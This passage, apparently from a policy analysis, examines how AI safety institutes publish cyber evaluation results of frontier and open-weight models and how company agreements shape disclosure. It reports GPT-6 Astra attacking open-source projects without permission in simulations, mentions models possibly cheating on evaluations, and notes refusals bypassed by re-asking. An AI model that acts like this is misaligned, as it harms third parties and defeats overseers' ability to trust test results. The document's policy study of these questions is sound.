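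AISI says that its staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated to get a reported score. Outsiders can't confirm this without the transcripts, so they must trust AISI's scoring. An institute could let another government's evaluators read the transcripts, which would give some independent assurance without making the answers public.

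Old tasks remain useful for comparing new models with earlier ones. AISI's July comparison used 70 of its 96 tasks for this purpose, and publishing those 70 would have spoiled the comparison. Contamination is therefore a reason to withhold tasks, solutions and transcripts, but not a model's name or score, since neither contains an answer.

### Two guides, applied to one report

Two published guides propose rules based on these considerations. One, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is on the Canadian government's website and is part of a series by members of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes. It advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to publish, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest.

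The guide distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness. It names three categories to consider withholding from the public:

- datasets that contain dangerous information;
- findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers;
- test sets at risk of contamination.

That list includes neither model names nor scores. AISI's Trends Report named no tested models, so it would not meet the guide's minimum.

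The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is more cautious. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wrote these tiers for biology. The public tier covers the research question, outline methods, key findings and limitations, and usually the names of the models. Detailed methods and interpretation go to trusted networks. Specific weaknesses and private datasets go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a government agency. An evaluator may share a weakness more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

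The Forum advises evaluators to name a model if the results would not significantly increase biological risks, or if the model is already public. It also advises them not to draw undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have poor safeguards. These recommendations conflict for a capable open-weight model, which is already public and usually has weak safeguards.

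AISI's July report on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro is such a case. The table applies both guides to it, treating the Forum's tiers as if they covered cyber.

| Item | Under the Canadian guidance | Under the Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the two models | Publish | Publish, since both are already public, but avoid highlighting a vulnerable model |
| Scores and the gap of 4 to 7 months | Publish with confidence intervals | Publish the main findings, and share detailed interpretation with trusted networks |
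| Attempts and token limits | Publish | Publish an outline, and share the full method with trusted networks |
| How AISI got past V4-Pro's refusals | Tell the developer and trusted bodies | Tell the developer privately |
| Tasks and solutions | Withhold most, but describe them and perhaps give invented examples | Publish a harmless example and keep the private set private |
| AISI's ties to developers | Publish | No specific advice |

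Both guides would let AISI publish most of what is in its report. The clearest exception is AISI's statement that it overcame V4-Pro's refusals by asking again. A strict reading of either guide would keep this method from the public, but that would achieve very little, because anyone whose request is refused is likely to try again.

AISI could also have followed the Canadian guidance more closely by mentioning its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose closed models were among those it used for comparison. Neither guide gives specific advice on prices, though the $1.19 figure may be more useful to a criminal than any of the scores.

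The Forum suggests that researchers who find that a model has crossed a capability threshold may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. It also reports that some experts want greater openness when a model is found to lack an ability. This caution may be sensible in biology, where a new vaccine can take months or years. The Forum's approach suits cyber least well when a model is dangerous, because network defenders can often act on a warning within days and have most to gain from details about the models that can break in.

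## How company agreements shape what is published

AISI can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. It needs the developer's help to test a closed-weight model before its release, and British law gives it no power to require it. The terms on which companies help therefore affect which results reach the public.

### From access to publication

According to AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI designs its tests and drafts its report, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make, before a company gives it a model. It does this because the time between getting a model and the model's release is often short.

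The company then gives AISI access to the model. AISI wants the version that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to turn other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It asks for regular discussions with the company's testers and for their internal results, which help AISI judge whether its own scores are plausible. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone somewhat beyond this by giving AISI non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work.

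A quick round of automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and writing up. The most intensive testing, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks. AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to fix a weakness. The findings may then appear in the developer's system card (the document reporting a model's tests and risks), on AISI's website, in both, or in neither.

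AISI and the companies both have secrets to protect during pre-release testing. AISI gives each major company and each pre-release test a code name, and only people on a named list can see the information. In return, it wants guarantees that the company will not log its tests, because logging could lead to contamination. A company may therefore ask to read a draft only to check for trade secrets, and AISI has its own reasons to leave details out.

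Much less is known about the rules for publication. AISI announced a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. In its summaries of the two agreements, AISI describes the subject of the work but doesn't mention confidentiality, review before publication or consent. It also appears to be unknown whether CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover these matters.

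The available evidence does not show that companies have a veto over publication. Anthropic and OpenAI both saw the institutes' findings in 2024 before releasing their models, and the institutes still published scores that put each new model behind a rival. In January 2026, a minister cited commercial sensitivities when refusing to say which models AISI was testing. This shows that the government considers companies' interests, but it may still make the final decision.

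### The system card and the institute's own page

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows that where a finding is published can affect when it becomes public. AISI found that in simulated cyber tests the model sometimes attacked open-source projects it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, included this finding. AISI published its own report 25 days later, on 28 September.

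OpenAI included the finding in its system card even though it was unfavourable. The section on AISI's tests describes the model's actions as malicious, gives a rate of 60 in 499 simulations (12%), and explains why behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

However, the section does not compare Astra with earlier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. This omission matters because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that many more people will have read, calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" without mentioning AISI's finding. As evidence, OpenAI cited a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

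Both comparisons can be right, since ordinary coding work and a frustrating cyber test are very different. But a customer who relied on OpenAI's documents would have thought Astra was the safer model, without knowing that an outside test suggested the opposite for one kind of behaviour. OpenAI updated the system card on 29 September, the day after AISI's report, to add an appendix on a new product. The card's change log doesn't mention adding AISI's comparison.

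The two publications also give different rates: 12% in the system card and 29.2% in AISI's own figure, which Constantin put in a headline. AISI may have run more scenarios after the card went out, or counted attacks differently. It had said in the card that follow-up experiments were under way, and these may also explain why its own report came out 25 days later. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for the delay.

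A system card comes out on the day customers start deciding whether to use the model, which is a big advantage. But the developer controls the timing, the position of the finding and everything around it, even if it leaves the institute's wording unchanged. AISI's finding was the headline on its own site, but in Astra's card it is in section 8.8 of a very long document.

An institute can also publish its own page too late to help early customers. The card's outside results on Astra's cyber capability came from Irregular. AISI published its cyber results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, 89 days after Astra's release. AISI may simply not have finished building its new range by September.

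### Models that need no permission

The institutes don't need this cooperation to test open-weight models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the tests or see them.

CAISI has published cyber scores for several Chinese models in this way, usually next to the scores of named American models. It published its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025, six days before AISI announced a Trends Report that named none of the models it had tested. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Two weeks later, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

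| Chinese model | Cyber test | Its score | American models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | GPT-5.5 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Unnamed models, average 76.2% |

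These reports contain information that the developers did not publish. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable overall as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

A company can give an institute special access and still have its model named in a published comparison. CAISI tested the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. It then published the models' names and scores.

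UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 gave model-specific results for two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but only an aggregate result for the leading American models, without naming them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) also describes the American models as unnamed.

ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a known flaw to running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without reaching the last and most dangerous stage on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole range in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about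 2% to 40%.

The unnamed models averaged 76.2%, well above the 57.2% that Mythos Preview had scored on the same test two weeks earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% the first time and 24% the second, so a change in the set-up probably explains only a small part of the difference. The unnamed group therefore probably included at least one model stronger than the Mythos Preview that CAISI had tested. The institutes did not explain why they left out the names. A company may not have agreed to publication, or the institutes may have thought that the names would distract from the result on Kimi K3.

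The timing of this assessment was unusually good. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the institutes published on 23 July, so defenders had some warning before the model became impossible to recall. But testing before the release made the assessment less thorough. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

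### Developers without published results

AISI covers a much broader range of models than in 2024, but several large developers are still missing. The table uses the publications listed on AISI's website up to late November 2026, plus the results of 1 December.

| Developer | Published AISI cyber results | What is public about access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, including Mythos Preview | Voluntary, with safeguards off |
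| OpenAI | Yes, including GPT-6.2 Astra | Voluntary, with safeguards off |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | Yes, in July 2026 | Open weights |
| Moonshot AI | Yes, jointly with CAISI | Tested before the weights were due |
| Google DeepMind | No publication devoted to its models | Gave early access to Gemini 3 |
| Microsoft | No publication devoted to its models | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| Meta and xAI | No publication devoted to their models | The government declined to say |

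No title on the list names a model from one of the missing companies, though such a model could still appear among the comparisons inside a paper.

AISI has not published model-specific cyber results for Google DeepMind's models, possibly because the company has not consented. Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because AISI lists Google DeepMind, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company that has worked with it on testing. AISI also says it regularly tests publicly available models to get baselines for comparison. It very likely has some cyber scores for Google's models already, though tests of the public version would understate what the model can do without safeguards.

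Yet AISI sometimes withholds results when it needs no one's consent to publish them. It kept its 2025 tests of open-weight models internal until July 2026, even though no developer controlled access to those models.

National interest is a better explanation for what CAISI publishes than for what AISI publishes. All four assessments above are of Chinese models, and each prominently features the comparison with America. The GLM-5.2 report even gives Z.ai's market value. But CAISI can't have a general rule against naming American models, since the same report names three. The absence of London-based Google DeepMind is weak evidence that AISI is protecting it, because Microsoft, Meta and xAI are missing too.

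Limited testing capacity probably explains more of the pattern. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the state of the art, and in July 2026 it chose its two open-weight models because each might be the best open-weight model in cyber. Developers whose models trail the frontier would rarely qualify. This would explain the pattern better for Microsoft, Meta and xAI than for Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 AISI thought worth testing before release. Outsiders can't tell whether Google objected, AISI had other priorities, or the results were not very interesting.

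### Whether compulsory publication would cost access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, thinks the voluntary system is inadequate. It says AISI has world-class technical staff but relies on companies' cooperation, and that its work is disconnected from regulatory action (reported in MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it identifies harm.

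The usual reply is that companies give AISI early access to their models because they trust it. A minister made roughly this point in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, saying that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to the transcript on the website Westminster Brief. On this argument, companies would stop sending AISI their models if they expected it to publish every damaging result, and then neither the government nor the public would be warned.

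OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence against a strong version of this argument. AISI announced in April that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in September that Astra attacked projects without permission more often than its predecessors. By 1 December OpenAI had still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. But OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated the most openly of any companies. The companies most likely to be put off by publication may well be those AISI has published nothing about, so OpenAI's behaviour can't settle the question.

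A legal right to test models would remove much, but not all, of the companies' bargaining power. A company could hand over a model as ordered but withhold the tools, internal results and technical advice that AISI now receives. AISI would then probably get lower scores, which readers might take as reassuring. A company could also delay its release in Britain, which is a small part of the world market.

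### What legal powers would and would not change

In June 2026, the United States government used legal power to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (one peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails). The public learned very little about why, and speakers in the Lords debate gave differing accounts of what had happened.

One peer said the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from anyone who was not a US citizen. Another understood that the US government had acted because of security flaws found in the model, and that American companies had also lost access. The minister said the models were unavailable worldwide.

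None of the speakers cited a published test, and the US government appears not to have published its evidence. AISI had tested both models before their launch. A peer claimed that AISI had found ways around their guardrails and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed this. She said AISI publishes its findings but would not discuss the American decision. Outsiders therefore knew which models the US government considered dangerous but could not check whether it was right.

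A British law might give AISI or a regulator similar power, but there is no bill to examine yet. In August 2025, MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* reported that the government was preparing to consult on one. Ten months later, a peer was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", and the minister answered that existing regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors. The powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants concern access, release and intervention. A regulator could have all of them and still not publish its test results, unless the law also required it to.

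The American proposals of late 2026 raise the same problem. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which is law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create a regulator but set no binding federal safety standards. Evaluations alone would not put any scores in public.
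- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The public would presumably learn whether a model had passed, which is much less than a score.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would probably see more than AISI does now, including models that the companies never release, but seeing more does not oblige them to publish more.
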